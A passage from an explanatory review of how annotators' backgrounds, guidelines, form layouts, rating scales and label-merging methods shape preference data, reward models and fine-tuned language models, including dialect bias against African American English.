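Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement beyond chance. The 73.9% in the first row looks much like the 72.6% among InstructGPT's annotators, but it represents less real agreement. A kappa of 0.20 implies that roughly four labels in five were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement:

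(0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20

Annotators given only a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed on. A developer who supplies a sentence or two of definition may therefore believe that annotators are applying a common standard when they are mostly applying their own. Anthropic's early annotators, who interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, may also have applied their own standards. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because the labels neither reflect one view consistently nor capture the range of views in a form anyone can interpret.

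Descriptive labels help with inclusion by revealing views that a developer might not have anticipated and by separating contested cases from clear ones. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in eight countries whose participants differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language was, but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. But descriptive labels require many annotators. Estimating what share of a population finds one text hateful, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 100 randomly chosen annotators, plus about 100 more for each group the developer wants to examine separately.

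Prescriptive annotation needs fewer people and can protect a group that would lose a majority vote. If the guidelines class a reclaimed slur as inoffensive when members of the group use it among themselves, annotators from outside the group can apply that rule. People outside the project can also read a written rule and dispute it. But Röttger and colleagues warn that the rules may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part in choosing them. They recommend a diverse workforce even for prescriptive annotation, because no guidelines cover every case and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement.

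### Instructions that protect a dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed why speakers of a minority dialect may need such protection. They examined about 25,000 labelled tweets that Davidson and colleagues had published in 2017, the same set that Röttger and colleagues drew on for their experiment. Annotators were more likely to have called a tweet offensive the more its vocabulary resembled African American English (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on these labels flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of White users.

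The team then tested whether extra information would change the labels. Separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 1,351 tweets, with five labels per tweet in each group. A control group received no extra information. The "dialect" group saw each tweet's likely dialect, which software had estimated from its words, and instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The "race" group was asked to consider the author's likely racial background. Everyone judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering yes, maybe or no. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

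| Group | Offensive to me | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered annotators' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the instructions about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them personally.

These are large changes for a few lines of text, but their meaning is uncertain. The annotators, about three quarters of whom were White, may have recognised harmless phrases as harmless, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages cover all the tweets in the dialect, including any that were abusive, so they do not show whether annotators became more accurate or only more lenient.

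Recruiting more Black annotators might not have had the same effect, because the later experiment on annotators' attitudes found no such racial gap for its five posts in African American English.

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, tried to protect minority varieties of English with a scoring rule instead. Annotators decide whether a text targets another person or group, and separately score how aggressive it is. Openly aggressive words or content add one point, and intensifiers such as commands and rhetorical questions add half a point. Several items of the same kind count only once. A text counts as toxic only if it is both aggressive and directed at someone else.

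Hou applies the rule to a tweet in African American English. Its author remarks on a woman's obsession with her boyfriend, then admits to the same obsession. The tweet contains a vulgar word for a woman and a racial term that is often neutral within the dialect. Both are aggressive noun phrases under the rule, so together they score one point, which counts as mild aggression. But Hou judges that the tweet does not explicitly target anyone, so its final label is "non-toxic".

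The protection therefore depends on the decision about targets, and annotators agreed less on this than on aggression. When two trained linguistics students labelled 400 of the Davidson tweets, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.84 for aggression and 0.59 for targets. A friendly greeting containing the same racial term would also score a point for aggression. Because a greeting addresses someone directly, its label would depend on whether the annotator took it for an attack.

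On the final toxicity label, the two students reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for a pair of annotators who had no criteria. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of training, because one annotator in the second pair was a marketing student with no background in linguistics. Hou's main results measure agreement rather than error rates for each dialect, so it is unclear how much speakers of minority varieties benefited. Hou concedes that annotators who don't understand a community's expressions may misread them, and that better annotation design may not solve this.

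### Political instructions

A company can use guidelines to encode political positions as easily as to protect a dialect, and the public often learns what the guidelines say only through leaks. Röttger and colleagues mention a whistleblower who shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021. In 2025, Politico reported on changes to the guidelines for annotators who evaluate the answers of Apple's AI model.

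According to MobileSyrup (2025), the earlier guidelines classed "intolerance" as harmful and defined it to include discrimination, prejudice and bigotry. The 2025 version omitted that passage and a mention of "systemic racism". It still classed discrimination as harmful but listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a controversial topic. 9to5Mac reports that topics including DEI policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan were added to a list of sensitive topics that already included LGBTQ+ rights and gun control. The new version also gave annotators more detail on handling material about President Donald Trump, without changing how the model should behave on that subject.

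Commentators disagreed about the motive. MobileSyrup thought the changes were probably a response to Trump's executive order against DEI policies. AppleInsider considered them a routine update to keep the list of topics current, and saw no sign that Apple had deliberately adapted the guidelines to his politics. Apple denied changing its overall approach but, as 9to5Mac points out, did not deny the specific edits. None of these reports compares labels from before and after the change, so the effect on the model is unknown.

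xAI instructed internal reviewers to challenge its chatbot Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which credits Business Insider. In one example, employees flagged an answer suggesting that a diversity quota at Disney could support "meaningful representation". Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has described the company's aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

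Prescriptive guidelines are meant to make annotators set their own views aside, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that detailed ones largely succeed. If annotators follow such guidelines closely, recruiting a more varied workforce will do little to change the labels.

### The layout of the screen

Annotators with the same definitions can still produce different labels if the annotation form changes. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific to label 3,000 of the Davidson tweets. All read the same definitions and examples. Hate speech meant language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate its members, and offensive language meant language highly offensive to some people that falls short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both.

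The team randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet received three labels of each type per layout. The table gives the share of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech or as offensive.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with both labels and "neither" | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
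| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The highest share of hate-speech labels was a quarter higher than the lowest, a difference of about 600 labels in each set of roughly 9,000. Annotators who saw everything on a single screen used each of the two labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it requires the fewest clicks.

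The researchers suggest several possible causes. On the single screen, the hate-speech button came first, and some annotators may have picked one label and moved on, although they could select both. Seeing the two labels together may also have made annotators focus too much on the difference between them. In the layouts with two passes through the tweets, annotators used each label less when it came second, possibly because they were bored or tired. The experiment could not separate these explanations, and the researchers regretted not testing the single screen with its buttons in reverse order.

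The researchers then fine-tuned a separate BERT model, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times with different random starting points. For hate speech, agreement between the five models' predictions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. For offensive language, the single-screen model agreed less with the other four (0.68 to 0.75) than they did with one another (0.86 to 0.90).

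Some of this disagreement must be noise. With only three labels per tweet, two groups of annotators using the same layout would also have produced somewhat different data, and the experiment had no such pair to compare. But noise does not easily explain why the single-screen model stood out from the others on offensive language, since all five sets of labels were about the same size.

The models differed little in accuracy. When the researchers tested them on labels from all five layouts and weighted both classes equally, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models also did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that layout changes labels than that any layout produces a better model. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several layouts, so that a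 dataset does not depend on the quirks of one.

Preference data involves similar choices. Annotators may judge helpfulness and safety together, or separately in either order, and the rating scale may also affect the fine-tuned model. The results for tweets are a reason to test these choices, but they cannot show how large the effects would be. The Davidson collection, which also supplied tweets for the experiments by Röttger, Sap and Hou, began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so it is a poor sample of what people write to chatbots.

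### Label options that leave people out

The original labelling of the Davidson tweets treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues considered this too restrictive and difficult for annotators. Their form let annotators choose either label, both or neither.

Leaving out an "unsure" option can hide how often annotators are unsure. In the control group of the dialect experiment, annotators answered "maybe" 25.1% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. If the form had offered only "yes" and "no", the share of "yes" answers could have been anywhere from 42.5% to 67.6%, depending on how the "maybe" answers split. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that preference datasets rarely let annotators record that neither answer is better.

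Categories for people can have the same fault. Suppose a developer checks a model's stories for stereotypes by having annotators record each main character's gender. If the form offers only "man" and "woman", annotators must misclassify a non-binary character or leave the story out, and the check will miss any stereotypes about non-binary people.

A more inclusive form would offer "man", "woman", "non-binary or another gender", "not stated" and "unsure". Merging the last two would lose information, because "not stated" describes the text and "unsure" describes the annotator's doubt. But these options help only if developers use the answers instead of discarding them, as the InstructGPT team did with ties.

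### What written principles leave open

Even with a list of principles, annotators must settle some comparisons themselves. Buyl and colleagues call annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion" and distinguish three situations. In a consensus, at least one principle supports one of the answers and none supports the other, so the annotator has nothing to decide. In a conflict, different principles support different answers. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more directly helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. In a case of indifference, no principle supports either answer, and the annotator can choose for any reason.

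Better drafting cannot easily remove this discretion. Adding principles to cover more cases is likely to create more conflicts between them, and making principles more specific to reduce those conflicts leaves more cases uncovered.

Buyl and colleagues measured discretion by applying 21 principles to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 preference data and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer better followed each principle, or whether neither did. Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither answer.

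The team's first measure, "discretion arbitrariness", is the share of consensus cases in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles opposed. It was 28.9% in Anthropic's data and 14.4% for the general preferences in the Peking data. An annotator choosing at random would score 50%.

A second measure covers conflicts between principles. For each pair, the researchers counted how often annotators sided with each principle when the two conflicted. They converted these counts into a priority score for each principle by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of answers.

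In Anthropic's data, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. This order is unsurprising in a dataset about avoiding harm. Annotators did not favor any single principle in every conflict.

To compare two rankings, the researchers calculated the share of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite order. The Peking data include separate labels for which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking based on the helpfulness labels reversed about a quarter of the pairs in the ranking based on overall preferences, and the one based on the safety labels reversed about a third. Changing the question can therefore change which principles rank higher, even when the answers being compared are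 the same.

The word "arbitrariness" is stronger than the evidence supports. The annotators had not worked from these 21 principles, and the consensus was GPT-4o's reading of them. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, as one would expect when the same model makes both judgements. An annotator who went against it may have been careless, understood a principle differently, or had a good reason that was not on the list. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour GPT-4o's perspective over human values.

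Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, builds on these findings to argue that applying a principle always involves interpretation. A principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify which facts of a case matter, or how much weight to give it against another principle. The annotator, a tie-breaking rule or the procedure for merging labels may determine this, and nobody can tell which from the final label. A principle that protects a minority could therefore appear in the guidelines but still be overridden in most conflicts with other principles. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle prevailed over another, much as judges give reasons for their decisions.

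### Recording the guideline behind each label

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, developed guideline-centred annotation, which collects part of that record. In ordinary prescriptive annotation, annotators read the guidelines and then choose a label such as "sexist". In guideline-centred annotation, they select the guidelines that apply to a text without ever seeing the labels, and a fixed table converts each guideline into a label. Hiding the labels prevents annotators from choosing a label first and then looking for a guideline to justify it.

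This record could help with inclusion in two ways. If the guidelines contain a rule about dialect, the developer can check whether annotators applied it. The developer can also change the table without paying for new annotation. For instance, if reclaimed slurs have their own guideline, one product could treat them as acceptable and another as offensive. Such changes are possible only where the guidelines already separate the relevant cases. The method also does not readily suit descriptive annotation, which has no detailed guidelines to record.

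Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method with four annotators, who classified 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. One pair chose labels directly, and the other pair recorded guidelines. Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes for choosing labels, and did not improve agreement on the final labels. In two batches of 100 sentences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 and 0.58 for the pair who recorded guidelines, and 0.54 and 0.62 for the pair who chose labels. Only two people used each method, so personal differences could explain the gap.

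The extra time produced information that ordinary labels would not have shown. The pair who recorded guidelines chose the same label for 151 of the 200 sentences, but selected exactly the same guidelines for only 85 of those. For the other 66, they agreed on the label for at least partly different reasons. The pair who chose labels directly left no such record. They told the researchers that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied more on their own criteria.

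Annotators comparing chatbot answers would have to record which principle decided their choice and, when principles conflicted, which one they overrode. If this took two and a half times as long, as it did with the news sentences, the budget for 10,000 ordinary comparisons would pay for only 4,000. A developer could reduce the cost by asking for reasons on a random sample of comparisons, and still estimate how often annotators apply a rule meant to protect a particular group.

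## Do differences between annotators carry through into the model?

Annotators' backgrounds and the forms they fill in both affect labels, but fine-tuning pools thousands of judgements, which can either preserve the resulting differences in the model or cancel them out. Researchers have tested this by training separate models on different groups' labels and comparing the results. In the most direct of these experiments, the choice of annotators had a measurable but modest effect on the model, and how researchers processed the labels often had a larger effect.

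### Biases that annotators share

An annotator's bias is much more likely to reach the model if other annotators share it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show why by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator k prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂))))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it does not, and θₖ is annotator k's bias towards that attribute. If both answers are long, or neither is, the extra term is zero, so the bias has no effect on the choice.

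Ordinary DPO has no such term and doesn't use the annotator's identity. It can therefore fit only the tendency of the whole pool, not one annotator's preference for long answers and another's dislike of them. Equal and opposite biases cancel if equal numbers of annotators hold them, but a bias that most of the pool shares becomes a gap in reward, as in the earlier example of the career-minded annotators.

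Ferrara and colleagues tested DPO on a dataset with planted biases. They added a signature to each answer in existing pairs, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. Their average bias towards the favoured names was about 1, enough to raise the chance of choosing the answer with the favoured name from 50% to about 73% when the answers were otherwise equally preferred. Before training, the model was equally likely to use either kind of signature. After DPO, it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96.

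Real annotators had a similar effect. In MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by 227 people, annotators tended to favour longer answers, and training a model on their choices with DPO made its answers longer.

Adding the bias term to DPO removed 81% to 95% of the planted shift and about half of the lengthening. The planted test was easy because the simulated annotators chose according to the same formula that the correction assumes. A developer also has to name the attribute in advance. When the researchers corrected for only one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the model.

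If every annotator favours long answers, no amount of labelling can show whether length makes answers better or the annotators share a bias, because both explanations predict the same choices. Someone has to decide how often the model's answers should have an attribute like this, and Ferrara and colleagues call that a normative decision.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the judgements of real social groups change a model. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, almost all living in the United States or Germany. Each person read five prompts with a chatbot's responses and rated every response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with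 about three raters per response.

All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile. The responses came from an open model without safety filtering. For some responses, the researchers told the model to answer as a persona, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants therefore saw a wide range of responses, including violent ones.

Men tended to rate responses as less toxic than women did. The 18% difference that the paper reports is in odds, so if half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. Men also saw less stereotyping. Conservative participants rated responses as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both scales than White participants did. People in their fifties found responses less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. Living in Germany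 instead of the United States made no significant difference on any of the five scales.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The team estimated 70 such effects, and seven had p-values of about 0.01 or lower. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. But people in the same group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

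The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety restrictions. For each pair of groups, they trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from both. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no rating for emotional awareness.

| Groups compared | Difference in people's ratings | Difference between the resulting models |
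|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Odds of a higher toxicity rating 18% lower | Toxicity score 0.035 higher |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Odds of a higher emotional awareness rating 27% higher | 4.9 percentage points fewer emotionally aware answers |
| Black participants, compared with White participants | Odds of a higher emotional awareness rating 44% higher | 4.6 percentage points fewer emotionally aware answers |

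All three differences between the models were statistically significant and consistent across the seven base models. But all seven learned from the same ratings, so their consistency does not rule out an accident in one group's sample, which would have affected every model. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings per scale, and the groups did not judge exactly the same material because each person rated five randomly drawn responses. Ali and colleagues do not report training models on random halves of the participants, which would have shown how large a difference chance can produce.

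### Why generous raters correct a model less

The table shows that Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings produced fewer emotionally aware answers. This is probably because models learn from differences between responses during fine-tuning, not from how high the ratings are overall.

DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. The paper's supplement treats the response that participants rated higher on the chosen scale as accepted and the lower-rated one as rejected. Suppose one response to a sad message is cold and another is sympathetic. A strict rater gives them 2 and 4 for emotional awareness, so the model learns to prefer the sympathetic one. If a generous rater gives both a 4, neither response is preferred and the model learns nothing from the pair.

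Generous ratings produce this effect only if they bunch together at the top of the scale or the group ranks the responses differently. A rater who adds one point to everything would give the responses 3 and 5, producing the same training pair as the strict rater. Groups that give equal numbers of ratings can still produce different numbers of pairs. Ali and colleagues do not report how many pairs each group's ratings produced, so it is unclear whether the ratings bunched together or the rankings differed.

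The same mechanism has the expected effect on toxicity. When a group sees little wrong with a response, its feedback does little to train the model to avoid it. The starting models had no safety restrictions, so those that were corrected less gave more toxic answers.

The results do not show that White or liberal participants gave better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini scored the responses and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to theirs. The team compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this does not show whether Black or conservative readers would agree with the scores. The experiment did not ask each group which model's answers it preferred, so it shows that the groups' ratings led to different models but not which model served which group better.

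This is also a problem for the paper's conclusion that inclusive approaches make models safer. The final toxicity score reflects one view of harm, so it can't be used to show that including other views is worthwhile. Based on these results, a developer who judged annotators only by that score would have reason to recruit women and leave men out.

### Whether effects spread beyond the rated quality

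Differences between groups in one quality did not carry over to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and models trained on the two groups' emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

Groups might still influence a model in ways that aren't obvious from their ratings. For instance, Americans and Britons comparing answers about cooking could prefer slightly different wording, and a model trained on those preferences could in principle pick up national attitudes too. A small experiment tested this by fine-tuning separate copies of a half-billion-parameter model on neutral conversations from PRISM, using about 600 comparisons each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The resulting models differed slightly in formatting, such as how often they used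 colons and question marks. On international survey questions, none came reliably closer to the opinions of the country whose annotators had trained it.

This null result is weak evidence because it comes from few comparisons and a small model. Preference data can carry hidden signals under other conditions. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO on up to 30,000 examples picked up a liking for particular animals this way, most strongly for cats and lions. But a liking for one animal is much simpler than a nation's range of political opinions, so the result shows that hidden transmission is possible without showing that it happens with human groups.

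### Rating scales and ways of merging

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings while keeping the annotators the same. They converted the five-point toxicity ratings to three-point and two-point scales, and trained models on each version. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point and 0.198 with the two-point. The reduction was about 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the two-point scale.

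Kern and colleagues compared layouts that annotators saw, but these scales were applied after annotation, so the comparison measures what is lost when a developer simplifies ratings already collected. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" removes a distinction that the rater made, and the two-point version also discarded every neutral rating. People who saw only two options from the start might have answered differently.

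The larger effects came from five ways of handling disagreement. The item counts in the table are derived from the size of the dataset. The count for consensus is an estimate, because raters disagreed about 85% of responses.

| Method | Ratings or responses available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every individual rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
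| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's answer at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators is useful information, and that majority voting and consensus suppress minority perspectives. Keeping every annotator's ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting and six times as much as consensus.

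The amount of data could explain much of this. Keeping all ratings gives the model about three times as many judgements as majority voting, and consensus leaves only a twentieth as many. A model trained on very little data will change very little, whether or not the missing data came from a minority. The poor result for consensus is therefore almost no evidence about whose views it removed.

The amount of data does not explain the result for averaging as easily. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158, although both started from the same number of responses. The two methods may have produced different numbers of training pairs, which the paper does not report.

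The difference probably has more to do with how majority voting works on this dataset. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, the ratings tie, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The "majority" label is then one person's answer, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking a rater at random. The average of the same three ratings is 2.67, which rounds to 3 and reflects all of them. Such ties would be rare with ten raters and two options.

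The success of averaging also weakens the claim about minority perspectives. An average, like a vote, merges all the ratings into one number, from which the dissenting ratings can't be recovered. If the benefit came from preserving disagreement, averaging should have done clearly worse than keeping every rating, but the two performed comparably. The simplest explanation is that models learn more from labels that use all the available information and are less noisy. Whether minority views survive is a separate question that depends on how merging treats them.

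A model can become less toxic without treating people more fairly. It could get a very low toxicity score by refusing to discuss gender at all, which would not help someone asking about discrimination at work. Automatic judgements of toxicity can also be biased, as Sap and colleagues showed for African American English. The experiment did not test whether any of the five methods made the model equally useful to women and men or reduced stereotypes in its answers.

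Finally, the team compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average. When the team trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. DPO also raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for GRPO.

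DPO on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, and adding the emotional awareness ratings made that reduction about a third smaller. The two goals sometimes conflict. About a fifth of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated toxic by the same standard of agreement. For example, a furious reply that sides with an upset user could easily be both emotionally aware and toxic.

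These toxicity results all use the same 0-to-1 scale, so they can be compared directly. Replacing men's ratings with women's changed the score by 0.035. Using a five-point rating scale instead of a two-point one changed it by 0.044, keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote by 0.084, and choosing DPO over GRPO by 0.139. In this experiment, each of these technical choices had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender. But they mostly affected how strongly the model followed the ratings, whereas changing the raters changed the ratings themselves.

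### Whether a group's own model predicts it best

If groups have distinct views, a model trained on one group's labels should predict that group's judgements better than other models do. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) tested this and mostly found no such advantage. Its models predict judgements instead of writing answers, so they are more like reward models than chatbots.

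The team paid 1,000 people to judge pairs of often toxic comments that had the same meaning but referred to different groups. One might insult Catholics, for example, and the other say the same about women. Participants decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and leave the other. Each person judged 20 pairs from a set of 1,500, which the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed on them especially often. Participants also guessed how the average American would answer.

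Age, politics and education were all linked to people's own answers. The odds of accepting different treatment were about 21% lower for people whose education ended at high school than for people with a bachelor's degree. They were 19% lower for political independents than for Democrats, while Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. People aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds of accepting different treatment themselves than younger people did, but 27% higher odds of thinking that the average American would accept it.

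These contentious pairs didn't provide enough data to train the classifiers, so the researchers added an earlier dataset. Most of it recorded only people's guesses about what the average American thinks. The classifiers therefore learned how different groups perceive public opinion rather than what members of those groups believe. The gap between two groups' guesses can differ from the gap between their views, as it did for age.

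The team fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each group's labels and tested each model on labels from several groups. The table shows the results for race. The scores weight both answers equally, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training labels from | Tested on non-White annotators | Tested on White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |
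| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted non-White annotators' labels better than the classifier trained on non-White annotators' labels did. Age showed a similar pattern. The classifier trained on labels from people under 38 predicted older annotators' labels with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the one trained on older annotators' labels. Across comparisons, accuracy depended more on whose labels the classifier had to predict than on whose labels it was trained on. Labels from White, female, older and politically independent annotators were generally easier to predict.

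Lerner and colleagues suggest that unequal amounts of data and unequal disagreement within groups may have contributed. Their method may also have hidden some real differences. Before each test, they adjusted the classifier's cut-off to suit the group whose judgments it would predict. If one group says "unfair" more readily than another but ranks the pairs in much the same order, this adjustment removes the difference. A reward model in use is not adjusted for each user in this way.

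On a test set with labels from everyone, classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy, but those trained on labels from different political groups did not. This is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding. Changing the group of annotators changes the model, but the new model does not necessarily represent that group well, particularly if the group's labels are few or inconsistent.

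The largest groups dominate a single classifier trained on all labels, so the researchers then tried giving groups equal weight by training a classifier on each group and combining their predictions by vote. The vote predicted the labels of eight of nine broad demographic groups significantly better than the single classifier did. For narrower groups, such as older White women who were Democrats, it was significantly better in nine of 24 cases and never significantly worse.

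With equal weight, however, the accuracy gap between White and non-White annotators grew from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.4% for White annotators and from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White annotators. It did not improve for people under 38. The largest improvement was about 10 points, for older non-White Republican women, but the data contained only five of them.

It is also unclear whether equal weight caused the improvement. Combining several classifiers usually increases accuracy because their individual errors partly cancel. A fair test would have compared the group classifiers with an equal number of classifiers trained on random subsets of annotators, but Lerner and colleagues compared them only with a single classifier. They did find that training on every individual label worked better than training on majority votes, which agrees with Ali and colleagues'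 result on a different task.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about gender-diverse people. Only 18 of the 1,095 participants in the experiment by Ali and colleagues used "they" as their pronoun. Lerner and colleagues had 12 non-binary participants, too few to include in their analysis of gender.

### How much bias fine-tuning adds

Experiments that change the annotators can show what annotators contribute, but they use small, purpose-built datasets. Other researchers have examined finished reward models for bias. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of demographic groups. The scores matched several groups' opinions poorly and were sometimes higher for harmful stereotypes. Prompting a reward model to adopt a particular group's preferences did not solve the problem.

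Dialect allows a more controlled test, because the same message can be written in two forms. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and used software to translate the prompts and responses into African American English. They then tested whether 17 popular reward models still scored the better response higher. All 17 were less accurate on the translated versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

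Some of the errors would matter to users. One reward model favoured a sympathetic response that suggested talking to a vet when the question was about where to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a bare refusal in the translated version. Another reward model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but not when it was in African American English.

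The reward models also gave lower scores to responses in African American English than to the same responses in mainstream English, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This effect is large, but it may partly reflect the quality of the translations, because reward models may give lower scores to odd-sounding text in any dialect. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect found that the translation method preserved meaning well, but they rated its naturalness at only about 3 out of 5.

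Results on human-written texts were mixed. Six reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave higher scores to the African American English versions, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. So the evidence that reward models are less accurate on the dialect is fairly consistent, but the finding that they generally score it lower depends on machine translation.

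All 17 reward models favoured responses in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained with them would learn to steer conversations away from the user's dialect. It is uncertain whether users would mind. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one using standard English. They argue that developers should leave such decisions to speakers of the dialect.

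The annotators may not be responsible for all of these gaps. A reward model normally starts as a pre-trained language model, which may have had trouble with the dialect before it was trained on any human comparisons. Mire and colleagues found that common preference datasets contain little African American English, which they regard as a plausible but partial explanation for the gaps. They also cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues in which preference tuning had unequal effects across several English dialects.

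Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for such trouble at each stage of a model's development. The paper mainly uses reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American English, with the same correct answers. Recent models from every family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still did worse on the African American English versions.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokeniser, which splits text into the short pieces a model processes. Tokenisers split African American English into slightly more pieces per word. Elle therefore gave nine models the problems one character at a time, which removes the usual splitting. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so the tokeniser's behaviour at the time of use was not the main cause.

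Nine base models, not yet fine-tuned, were also worse at predicting the dialect. On average, they gave each piece of text in African American English about 57% of the probability they gave to pieces in the standard version. Elle also calculated how training on each problem would change a model's parameters. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects would change the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated problems in standard English would.

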